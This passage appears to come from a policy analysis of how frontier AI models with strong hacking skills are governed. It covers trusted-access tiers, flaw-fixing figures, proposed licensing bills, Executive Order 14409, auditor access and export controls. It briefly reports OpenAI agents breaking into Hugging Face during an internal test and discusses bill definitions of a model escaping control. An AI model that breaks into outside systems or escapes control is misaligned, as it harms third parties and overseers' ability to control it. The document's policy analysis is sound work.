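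Outsiders can check very little of this because companies often fix their own products without announcing it, but fixes to open-source software are public. According to Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), Claude models had identified 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the volunteers and companies that maintain 680 projects, who had fixed 629 of the reported flaws, or about one in eight.

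VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, counting only 217 fixes against all 37,966 candidates. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's count with the dashboard's and found both genuine. The 217 are findings that Anthropic's detailed ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix. Maintainers cannot fix flaws nobody has reported to them, which rules out most of the 37,966. One in eight is the fairer figure, and even that may understate the maintainers' work, since 3,225 of the reports went out without an outside check and some will have been false.

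Other parts of VulnCheck's criticism hold up better. Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real applies only to the one-sixth that outside firms reviewed. The figure also includes flaws that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer does not intend to fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. In November, Anthropic lowered its totals after finding many duplicates among its reports (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

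VulnCheck also points out that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers found them.

Human work limits how quickly flaws are fixed. Someone must reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, write a report and design a fix, and in open-source projects that person is often a volunteer. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Repairs go faster when the owner of the code searches for the flaws. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. The programme therefore seems to have given a real head start to large companies that own their software, and a smaller one to open-source projects.

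### Matching answers to credentials

The access tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI are for hacking. Anthropic's biology safeguards stay on at every level of its cyber programme, so a virologist with Red Team Access would face the same blocks as anyone else. Giving vetted users a head start is also harder to justify in biology, because a maintainer may patch a serious software flaw in two weeks, while a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it.

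Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes a single design that would cover both biology and hacking. Suppose someone asks which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The question might come from an immunologist working on a vaccine, or from an attacker who has split a plan to make a virus evade immunity into several innocent-looking questions. The wording is the same either way, and an attacker can easily invent a respectable reason for asking, so a model that relies only on the text will refuse some researchers and help some attackers.

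Wybitul proposes checking users' credentials when a model's answer falls in a high-risk field such as advanced virology or advanced hacking. A classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) would check the answer's field as the model writes it. If the field is high-risk and the user lacks the right credential, such as an email address at a recognised laboratory and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for it, the system would stop the answer and explain what proof the user needs. It would let borderline answers through with extra logging, and refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

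The classifier is the hard part. Developers already screen answers with separate programs, but a small, fast program may miss something that a more capable model has disguised. Wybitul proposes building the detector into the model through gradient routing. In ordinary training, a model's errors on an example produce a signal, the gradient, that adjusts weights throughout the network. With gradient routing, the gradient from virology examples would adjust only one small module, and a switch would learn to turn that module on whenever the model needed it. The model would need the module to answer a virology question well, and turning it on would trigger the credential check.

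This part is theoretical, and Wybitul reports no experiments. Earlier work had shown promise in smaller models, but nobody had yet shown that the version with switches worked in large ones. The developer would also have to choose the risky fields before the main training run. Anthropic's benchmark has now provided a practical test, in hacking, of the simpler idea of loosening a safeguard for users with proven credentials. However, a credential shows only where someone works, not why they are asking.

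### Letting companies agree to hold back

Vetted users lose their head start when another developer releases an equally strong model without safeguards. A company that restricts access also risks losing customers to one that does not. Competitors could agree to wait, but an agreement to limit what they sell might break US antitrust law.

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, introduced in both houses of Congress on 23 July 2026, would create an exemption letting companies share information about AI security risks and coordinate to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). Its sponsors are Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, with Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides. The coordination would have to be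 solely for reducing security risks, and companies would have to give written notice first. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop anyone who abused the exemption.

The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against distillation, in which foreign developers train models on the answers of American ones. Distillation also matters for trusted access, because a rival that copies a restricted model's skills shortens the head start for vetted users. Google and several AI safety groups endorsed it. The bill would not require any company to wait, so its effect would depend on whether the leading developers wanted to, and a developer outside the agreement could still release first.

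Large companies could use security as an excuse to divide the market or keep newcomers out. The limits on purpose, the notice and the Attorney General's power are meant to prevent this. But a single-purpose rule is hard to enforce when the same delay protects both the public and a company's lead.

### Who gains, who waits and who chooses

Early access to a strong model is commercially valuable, and the first people to get Mythos worked mostly for large companies. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Glasswing's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, so rival firms without the model had reason to complain. A developer that favours its biggest customers would choose much the same partners as one that favours the most important software.

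The argument for the list is that a flaw in Windows or Linux endangers small organisations as well as large ones, so a repair by Microsoft also protects a dentist outside Glasswing. This is a good reason to start with the companies that make widely used software, but a weaker reason to keep other security firms waiting. In June, when it had admitted about 200 organisations, Anthropic itself thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

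Since October, smaller defenders have been able to apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer applications in two days. It has also set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security. Individual researchers still cannot get Red Team Access, however skilled they are, and a testing firm registered less than a year ago must provide stronger proof, such as an industry accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. These rules keep out fake companies, but they also exclude some honest ones.

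Foreign users' access also depends on the US government, not only on the company. Glasswing has partners in many countries, but the US order of June 2026 against foreign access to two Anthropic models showed how quickly they could lose access. RUSI expects such restrictions to push other countries towards open-weight models, including Chinese ones, which no American company can withdraw. If so, a strict programme could lose influence over the users it is most meant to supervise.

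The developer also decides for itself how dangerous its model is, who deserves access and whether the programme has worked, even though it benefits from a reputation for making models too powerful to sell freely. The security expert Bruce Schneier (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*) called Glasswing a fantastic piece of publicity, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic, however, cites the UK AI Security Institute, which reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

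Anthropic has a fair reason for some of the secrecy, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. It also publishes a hash of each open-source finding that it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Any change to the text changes the code, so outsiders can later confirm that Anthropic did not rewrite a finding. The hashes don't cover the much larger number of flaws that partners found in private.

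RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are refused access. Anthropic answered part of this in October by publishing detailed requirements. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic still makes the decision. In April, it suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually take over such work. Such a body would address RUSI's concerns better than any change to Anthropic's own forms.

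### Who would get Model X

Suppose Model X's developer copied Anthropic's tiers. Any customer could use Model X to review code or patch a known flaw, but the safeguards would stop the model from writing an attack. A hospital's security team could get Defense Access and use Model X to analyse malicious software found on its network. A freelance researcher with a passport and a record of reporting flaws could also get Defense Access.

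A bank's in-house attack team could get Red Team Access for up to 75 people and use Model X to break into the bank's own systems, if someone with authority over those systems approved each test. The freelance researcher could not get this access. A firm that tests the controls of power grids could apply for Specialized Access for up to 25 people, which would require a review involving the US government. The grid's ordinary security staff would normally stay at Defense Access. A small clinic with no security staff might never use Model X directly, but could receive patches through a product that runs the model in the background.

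A ransomware gang would get only the public version, unless it got through vetting by deception or stole an approved account. The tiers would not restrict the company's own staff, whatever their nationality, and a foreign customer could prove its identity with foreign documents. The developer could still cut off any customer that broke its rules, and a government order could cut off foreign customers even if they had followed those rules.

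## The case for government approval before release

Under trusted access, a developer judges how dangerous its model is and chooses who may use it. Supporters of licensing want a public authority to judge the danger before the developer releases the model. So far, US government reviews have been mostly voluntary. Executive Order 14409 created one for models with strong hacking skills, and by December 2026 members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let the government block a dangerous model.

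### Why supporters want permission first

Drug companies must run clinical trials and get FDA approval before selling a new medicine. Aircraft makers must get a new design certified before it can carry passengers. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that nothing equivalent exists for AI. Developers test their models privately, and outside auditors often need data and computing power that private companies control. Hatheway credits Anthropic with trying to be responsible when it held back Mythos, but thinks a safety system should not depend on which chief executive is in charge.

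Approval before release matters most where a mistake is hard to undo. Once strangers have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall them the way a carmaker recalls a faulty car. A developer that keeps its weights closed can withdraw the model, which stops new misuse but does not undo earlier harm. If a gang has used the model to steal a hospital's patient records, the gang still has the records and any malicious program the model wrote for it.

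Supporters also think companies cannot hold back on their own for long. Senator Adam Schiff made this argument in October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Developers and countries are under pressure to build stronger systems before their competitors do, so a company that puts safety first may fall behind. Schiff also sponsors an antitrust exemption that would let companies agree to wait, whereas a licensing law would make all of them wait.

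An approved AI model would deserve less confidence than an approved drug. A drug trial tests one product against a particular disease, whereas people use a general-purpose model for thousands of purposes, and testers may miss a dangerous skill. This weakens the case for treating approval as a guarantee, but a test that catches some dangerous models can still be worth having.

### From the 2023 plans to the present

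In 2023, OpenAI publicly supported licensing for powerful frontier models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. That September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a short plan for an independent body that would license companies developing advanced general-purpose models. The plan never became law, and the federal government later opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

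ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed a more detailed scheme with three licences. A company would need one to run a data centre above a certain size, one to train a model with more than a certain amount of compute, and one to put a trained model to significant new uses. The training licence would let a regulator step in before a dangerous model existed. If a rule applied only at release, thieves could steal the finished weights, or the company could misuse them, before the rule took effect.

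In 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to submit any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train to the Department of Energy for testing before release, and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Developers that refused would face daily fines. The department could propose a new threshold, but only Congress could put it into effect. One stated purpose of the bill, in the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is to give Congress evidence from tests before it writes permanent rules, which suits legislators who are not yet sure what a licence should require.

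By 2026 some developers again wanted the government to be able to block models. Anthropic published a framework for federal rules in June. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined possible legislation that would require companies to assess risks before they trained advanced models or used them internally. It would also let the government block models that failed independent tests. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he also suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a stronger one. He still opposed a full pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

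### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Section 3, on frontier models, gave three departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for models' advanced hacking abilities and to choose the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The Treasury shared the task with the Department of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and with Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was good at designing biological viruses but poor at attacking networks would not be covered.

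The NSA's director then decides which models to designate, in consultation with officials such as the national cyber director and the head of CISA. Developers cannot opt out of this step. The government tells a developer how its model did only "as appropriate" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute think tank, complained that the NSA decides using a benchmark that developers cannot see or contest.

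After designation, the process becomes voluntary. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before wider release, with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property, according to the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The developer and the government would then together choose trusted partners to receive access next, which might include companies that run critical infrastructure. The arrangement resembles Glasswing, except that officials see the model first and have a say in who gets it next.

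The order's framework also does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A developer can therefore refuse access and still release a covered model without breaking the order.

The Congressional Research Service identified several ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model. Major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing budgets. Even if every developer joined, the government would hold sensitive details about many models in one place, which would make its systems an attractive target for hackers.

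An official confirmed to reporters that the administration had finished the framework by 3 August and planned to discuss it with companies the next day, but would not describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). In September the government released 132 pages of records after the non-profit Protect Democracy requested them and sued. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that the records revealed very little. Outsiders therefore know the order's main steps but not the rules officials use to carry them out, which raises questions about how anyone could challenge a decision.

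### What a voluntary review means in practice

Government testing of unreleased models began before the order. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Its testing office, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was first called the AI Safety Institute. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results. They also gave officials no power to block a model's release.

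Officials can nonetheless affect a release, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, also known as Sol. At the government's request, OpenAI offered the model to a small group first, and officials cleared it for wide launch in July. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that the company also made significant changes at the government's request before the release. OpenAI complained that the government's actions were excessive for the safety problems officials had found.

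The administration had not finished its framework by then, so OpenAI was dealing with officials who had no settled procedure. OpenAI could also reasonably expect trouble if it refused a request. In June, the government had used export controls against its competitor Anthropic, which led Anthropic to disable two models for a time.

Given this history, opponents of licensing can argue that the government already gets most of what it needs without a new law. Supporters can reply that a law would at least specify the grounds for stopping a model and how long officials have to decide, which companies can't rely on when they negotiate case by case. Developers themselves complained about the improvised approach. In July the administration considered creating an independent AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the US securities industry regulates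 its own brokers.

### The September Accord and its auditors

In late September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a broader voluntary accord with President Trump that relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

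The White House's task force, the SI Force, has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. A White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, includes two more commitments. The companies are to announce, by the same day, a timetable for technical controls that monitor their models, including for unexpected access to outside systems, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

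A company that hires its own auditor also influences what the auditor sees. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company named four organisations whose staff would work as embedded assessors. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the objections of Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

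OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The access it granted may still be more than outside testers had before. But the assessors depend on OpenAI to extend it, and an employee who wants to report a problem quietly cannot easily do so through them. A law could set a minimum level of access that no company could negotiate down.

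### Three bills compared

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in who tests the models and how much a developer must prove before release.

| Bill | Stage in early December 2026 | Models covered | Who would test | How the government could stop a model |
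|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Announced on 3 December | Advanced models | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a release or order an emergency halt |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Trahan) | Revision of a July bill | Above 10^26 operations in the July text | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models |

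MONITOR comes closest to the licensing of medicines. A developer would have to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. According to Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, the bill targets "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. That fairly describes how officials handled GPT-5.6, but the order itself disclaims any power to require approval.

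The SAFE AI Act would go further in other respects. Government staff would work inside the companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. The models would have to meet government safety standards. Companies would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer increased its models' capabilities and require people to stay meaningfully involved in the work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

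The SAFE AI Act's attention to internal use addresses a serious weakness in any rule that applies only at release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test that involved a model the company had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A regulator that reviewed models only before public launch would have had no occasion to examine this one. On this point, the Act fits the incidents of 2026 better than MONITOR does.

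FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three, and Hashim and colleagues note that the revised version has no binding federal safety standards. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), describes in detail how a system built on private verifiers might work. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and places heavier duties on larger developers. A large developer is one that earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It would have to publish a safety framework and pay an independent auditor to check its compliance each year.

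A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also face assessment by an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. Because both conditions must hold, a company that spent $12 billion on AI but had only $3 billion in revenue would be exempt from this assessment, even if its model were the strongest in the world. AI companies can spend far more than they take in, so the revenue test could exclude a new company when it first builds something dangerous.

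The verifiers would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as a level at which the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the size and likelihood of each. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon such as a biological or cyber weapon, certain harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The bill excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

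The rule resembles the way a drug regulator accepts side effects in a medicine that saves lives. But drug regulators can count the patients who recovered and the patients who were harmed, while a verifier would have to weigh ordinary commercial benefits against a disaster that has never happened. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree, and the rule gives a developer with a popular product room to argue that a substantial risk is acceptable.

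The start dates differ too. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. The July version of FRONTIER gave officials 180 days to write the main regulations, and large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks and arrange audits. Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month wait the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. The emergency power only partly solves this, because officials must notice a danger before they can use it, and the embedded evaluators best placed to notice it would arrive later.

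Penalties are less settled. The SAFE AI Act would include civil penalties and an emergency power for serious and immediate dangers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The liability rule could cost a developer more than the fines if its agents damaged many companies at once. Hashim and colleagues give neither a start date nor penalties for MONITOR. Congress might consider something like the AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill that would let Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a covered system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

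Unlike the others, the Kill Switch Act would not require review before release. It would mainly require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and to report incidents within 15 days. This costs developers less and does not delay launches, but it helps only with harms that a shutdown can still limit. The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, since it excludes structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others.

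The July FRONTIER bill would have stopped states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November revision would replace only weaker state laws, setting a federal minimum. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July version, is not formally part of the revision, and Celeste Maloy of Utah was the only Republican behind any of the three bills. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but AP describes passage as difficult, partly because President Trump objects to measures that might hinder the industry.

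### Would approval take too long?

Critics of licensing worry most about losing ground to competitors abroad. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, David Sacks, an informal adviser to Trump and formerly the White House's lead AI official, blamed the result on America "tying itself in knots", including by pushing for government approval of models. Delay can also hurt the people the rule is meant to protect, because security teams cannot use a model with strong hacking skills to find flaws while it is in review, and foreign developers keep working in the meantime.

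A deadline for government review addresses much of this objection. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before first releasing them. The NSA would have 30 days to examine a model's hacking ability and its usefulness for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

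Anthropic estimated that its rivals would take 6 to 12 months to catch up with Mythos. A 60-day review would use up between a sixth and a third of that head start if defenders had no access to the model in the meantime. Letting vetted defenders use it during the review would save most of the head start, but it would give some people a model that nobody had finished checking. Most developers already spend time on safety testing. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks in 2026 to improve security and alignment, so a leading company can survive delays of this length.

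The wait for approval depends mainly on the number of qualified testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that a proposed testing requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every frontier release. It suggests that, with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. Having so few developers makes the task manageable, but each releases many models and modifies them afterwards, so a rule has to specify which changes need a new review.

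If developers may release a model when the agency misses its review deadline, an agency with too few testers will let models through unexamined. If developers must wait instead, the same shortage becomes a ban that nobody decided on. Gottheimer and Lawler chose the first rule, while MONITOR's approval rule, as described, appears closer to the second. The first is reasonable for ordinary upgrades but hard to defend for a model that has already shown dangerous skills in early tests. A law could let the agency pause the deadline in those cases, provided it gave its reasons.

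Domestic review cannot stop a foreign company from publishing model weights that anyone can download. This limits what licensing can achieve, especially for capabilities that developers in several countries are about to reach, but it does not justify a country allowing the release of its own strongest models without review while it still leads.

### Would the industry end up writing the rules?

Regulators sometimes come to serve the industry they supervise, a problem known as capture. AI regulation seems especially exposed to it because so few experts work outside the industry. Hatheway reports that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is privately owned, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs take jobs in the private sector. An agency that needed people to test frontier models would mostly have to recruit them from the companies that build the models, and those recruits might expect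 to return.

Plans for an industry-backed regulator show how this could happen. The body the administration considered in July would have given AI and financial companies a larger part in setting safety standards. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had published a similar plan, which Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised. Companies know more about their models than officials do, so their involvement would probably make the standards more practical, but it would also give them influence over how hard the tests were.

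Anthropic's draft bill, circulated to members of Congress, is a more specific example. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if officials could foresee harm in the near future on the scale that the July FRONTIER bill calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

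Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft favours the company's business interests and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The second criticism is persuasive, since the bill would take away powers that other agencies now have. Requiring a judge's approval does not simply favour industry, because it can also protect a company from officials who act without good evidence. The problem is that the bill combines a high threshold with a slow procedure. Amodei's later proposals were more demanding and would let the government block models after independent testing.

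Strict rules, like weak ones, can benefit large companies. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned in a September paper of "regulatory moats", rules that established companies can afford to follow and newcomers cannot, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The size tests in the FRONTIER bill partly prevent this by sparing small developers the most expensive duties, but they also miss some dangerous models from small companies, an uncomfortable tradeoff for a rule meant to address danger.

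The bills contain some protection against capture. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a verification organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and report where its money came from. The department would have to revoke an organisation's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too risky, unless the organisation had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored it. The SAFE AI Act uses government staff instead of private verifiers for its testing, and Gottheimer also prefers government testing because outside testers lack the necessary capacity and security clearances.

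Neither arrangement is safe by itself. Private verifiers can compete for customers by being lenient, and government testers can lose their best people to the companies they examine or come under political pressure. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework for a future bill, is stricter and would change the companies as well as the tests. AI companies would need a federal charter, renewable every ten years, and would have to put labour and public-interest representatives on their boards. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) adds that charter fees would fund the authority, so it would not depend entirely on yearly budgets. Congress would have to approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, which would invite the lobbying that critics of regulatory capture worry about.

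### How Model X would reach the public

Suppose the company finishes Model X on 1 March. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA could test Model X's hacking skills on the classified benchmark even if the company objected. The company could not check the score in advance. If Model X scored below the threshold, the company could release it as planned, possibly without learning how close the score was.

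If the NSA designated Model X a covered frontier model, the company could give the government access until 31 March. Officials might test whether Model X could break into systems like those that run banks or power grids, and might ask for stronger safeguards, as they did with GPT-5.6. The company and the government would then choose trusted partners, perhaps a few banks, utilities and software makers, who could use Model X to repair their systems before the public got access. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell how long this stage would last.

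The company could also refuse all of this and release Model X on 1 March without breaking the order. It would then risk the government using other powers against it, such as the export controls officials had used against Anthropic.

If MONITOR covered Model X, the company would have to let an independent verification organisation test the model, and it would need the government's approval before releasing it to anyone. Model X's 2 × 10^26 operations are twice the threshold in the July FRONTIER bill and the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill, so a similar definition would include it. If the tests showed that ordinary customers could easily get past the safeguards, the regulator could withhold approval until the company fixed them. The company's own engineers could probably continue to use Model X during the wait, because the approval MONITOR requires is for release.

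## The case for export controls on AI models

Congress has not passed any of the licensing bills, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already lets the Commerce Department require a licence before dual-use goods, software or technology go abroad. In June 2026, Commerce used the act to stop two models that were in use, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a new law or regulator.

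Speed is the best argument for export controls on AI models. A new regulation normally requires public notice and time for comments. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security can avoid this delay by sending a company a letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately. Anthropic received such a letter at 5:21 pm and had taken both models offline by 10 pm. The emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act and the AI Kill Switch Act might work as quickly, but neither is law.

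Export law is also designed to deal with foreign adversaries. A licensing requirement for release restricts access for a hospital in Ohio as well as a spy agency in Moscow. An export control can leave the hospital's access unrestricted and require permission only for certain countries, buyers or uses. Export controls therefore suit a government that mainly fears a hostile state obtaining a model and does not want to slow down its own companies.

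Closed AI models have a chokepoint for export controls, because every request goes through servers that the developer or its cloud partners run. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that software is hard to police because export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, since enforcement depends on tracking goods, for example by serial number. But Anthropic could switch its models off within hours, which no chipmaker can do with chips it has already shipped, although it could not separate its foreign users from its American ones.

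### How the control list works

Each item on a US export control list has an Export Control Classification Number. The entry under that number describes the item, often with a technical measurement such as a chip's performance. In the 2025 rule on AI, the number for model weights was 4E091, where 4 stands for computers and E for technology.

The exporter then checks whether the item needs a licence for its destination. Some entries apply to a few countries and others to the whole world. A licence exception allows a company to export without applying if it meets stated conditions. If no exception fits, the company must apply. The regulations often set a presumption of approval, under which officials normally grant the licence, or a presumption of denial, under which they normally refuse it.

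BIS can also require a licence for something that is not on the list by sending a particular company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a transaction is too risky. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Commerce does not publish the letters, but they often come before a broader public rule.

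Under the deemed export rule, sharing controlled technology inside the United States with a foreign person, meaning anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this rule covers only a "release" of technology or source code, the instructions programmers write. The rule expressly excludes object code, the version a computer runs. This limit matters for AI because a customer who sends questions to a closed model never receives its weights or source code.

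### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to add AI models to the export control list. On 13 January 2025, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule), which added a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS treated training compute as a reasonable proxy for performance. Perkins Coie estimated that the threshold was roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the rule on weights affected no existing model.

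The rule did not control open-weight models, and it exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model. If matching that model came to require 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt even though it was above the published threshold. This is sensible, since a licence protects little if a foreign buyer can download something as good. The exemption also gave the list an automatic way to drop older models, which many listing schemes lack. But the test compared compute rather than capability, so an inefficient closed model could remain controlled even if an open-weight model outperformed it.

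BIS controlled closed models built on open ones only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. For a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in total, 25% is 5 × 10^25, so a developer could add up to that many operations to an open model without triggering the control.

The rule sorted countries into three tiers, and a company's tier depended on both where it operated and where it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters. A Chinese company's German subsidiary therefore did not qualify for Germany's tier.

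| Tier | Countries | Closed weights above the threshold | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No licence for companies based here, if they stored the weights securely and outside Tier 3 | No licence, if the buyer certified that it would follow the rules |
| 2 | Every country outside the other two tiers, including allies such as Poland | Presumption of denial for companies based here | Presumption of approval until a national quota ran out, then denial |
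| 3 | Macau and arms-embargoed countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

Each Tier 2 country had a quota equivalent to roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which it could double by giving the US government certain assurances. Customers outside Tier 3 could order up to about 1,700 chips a year without a licence.

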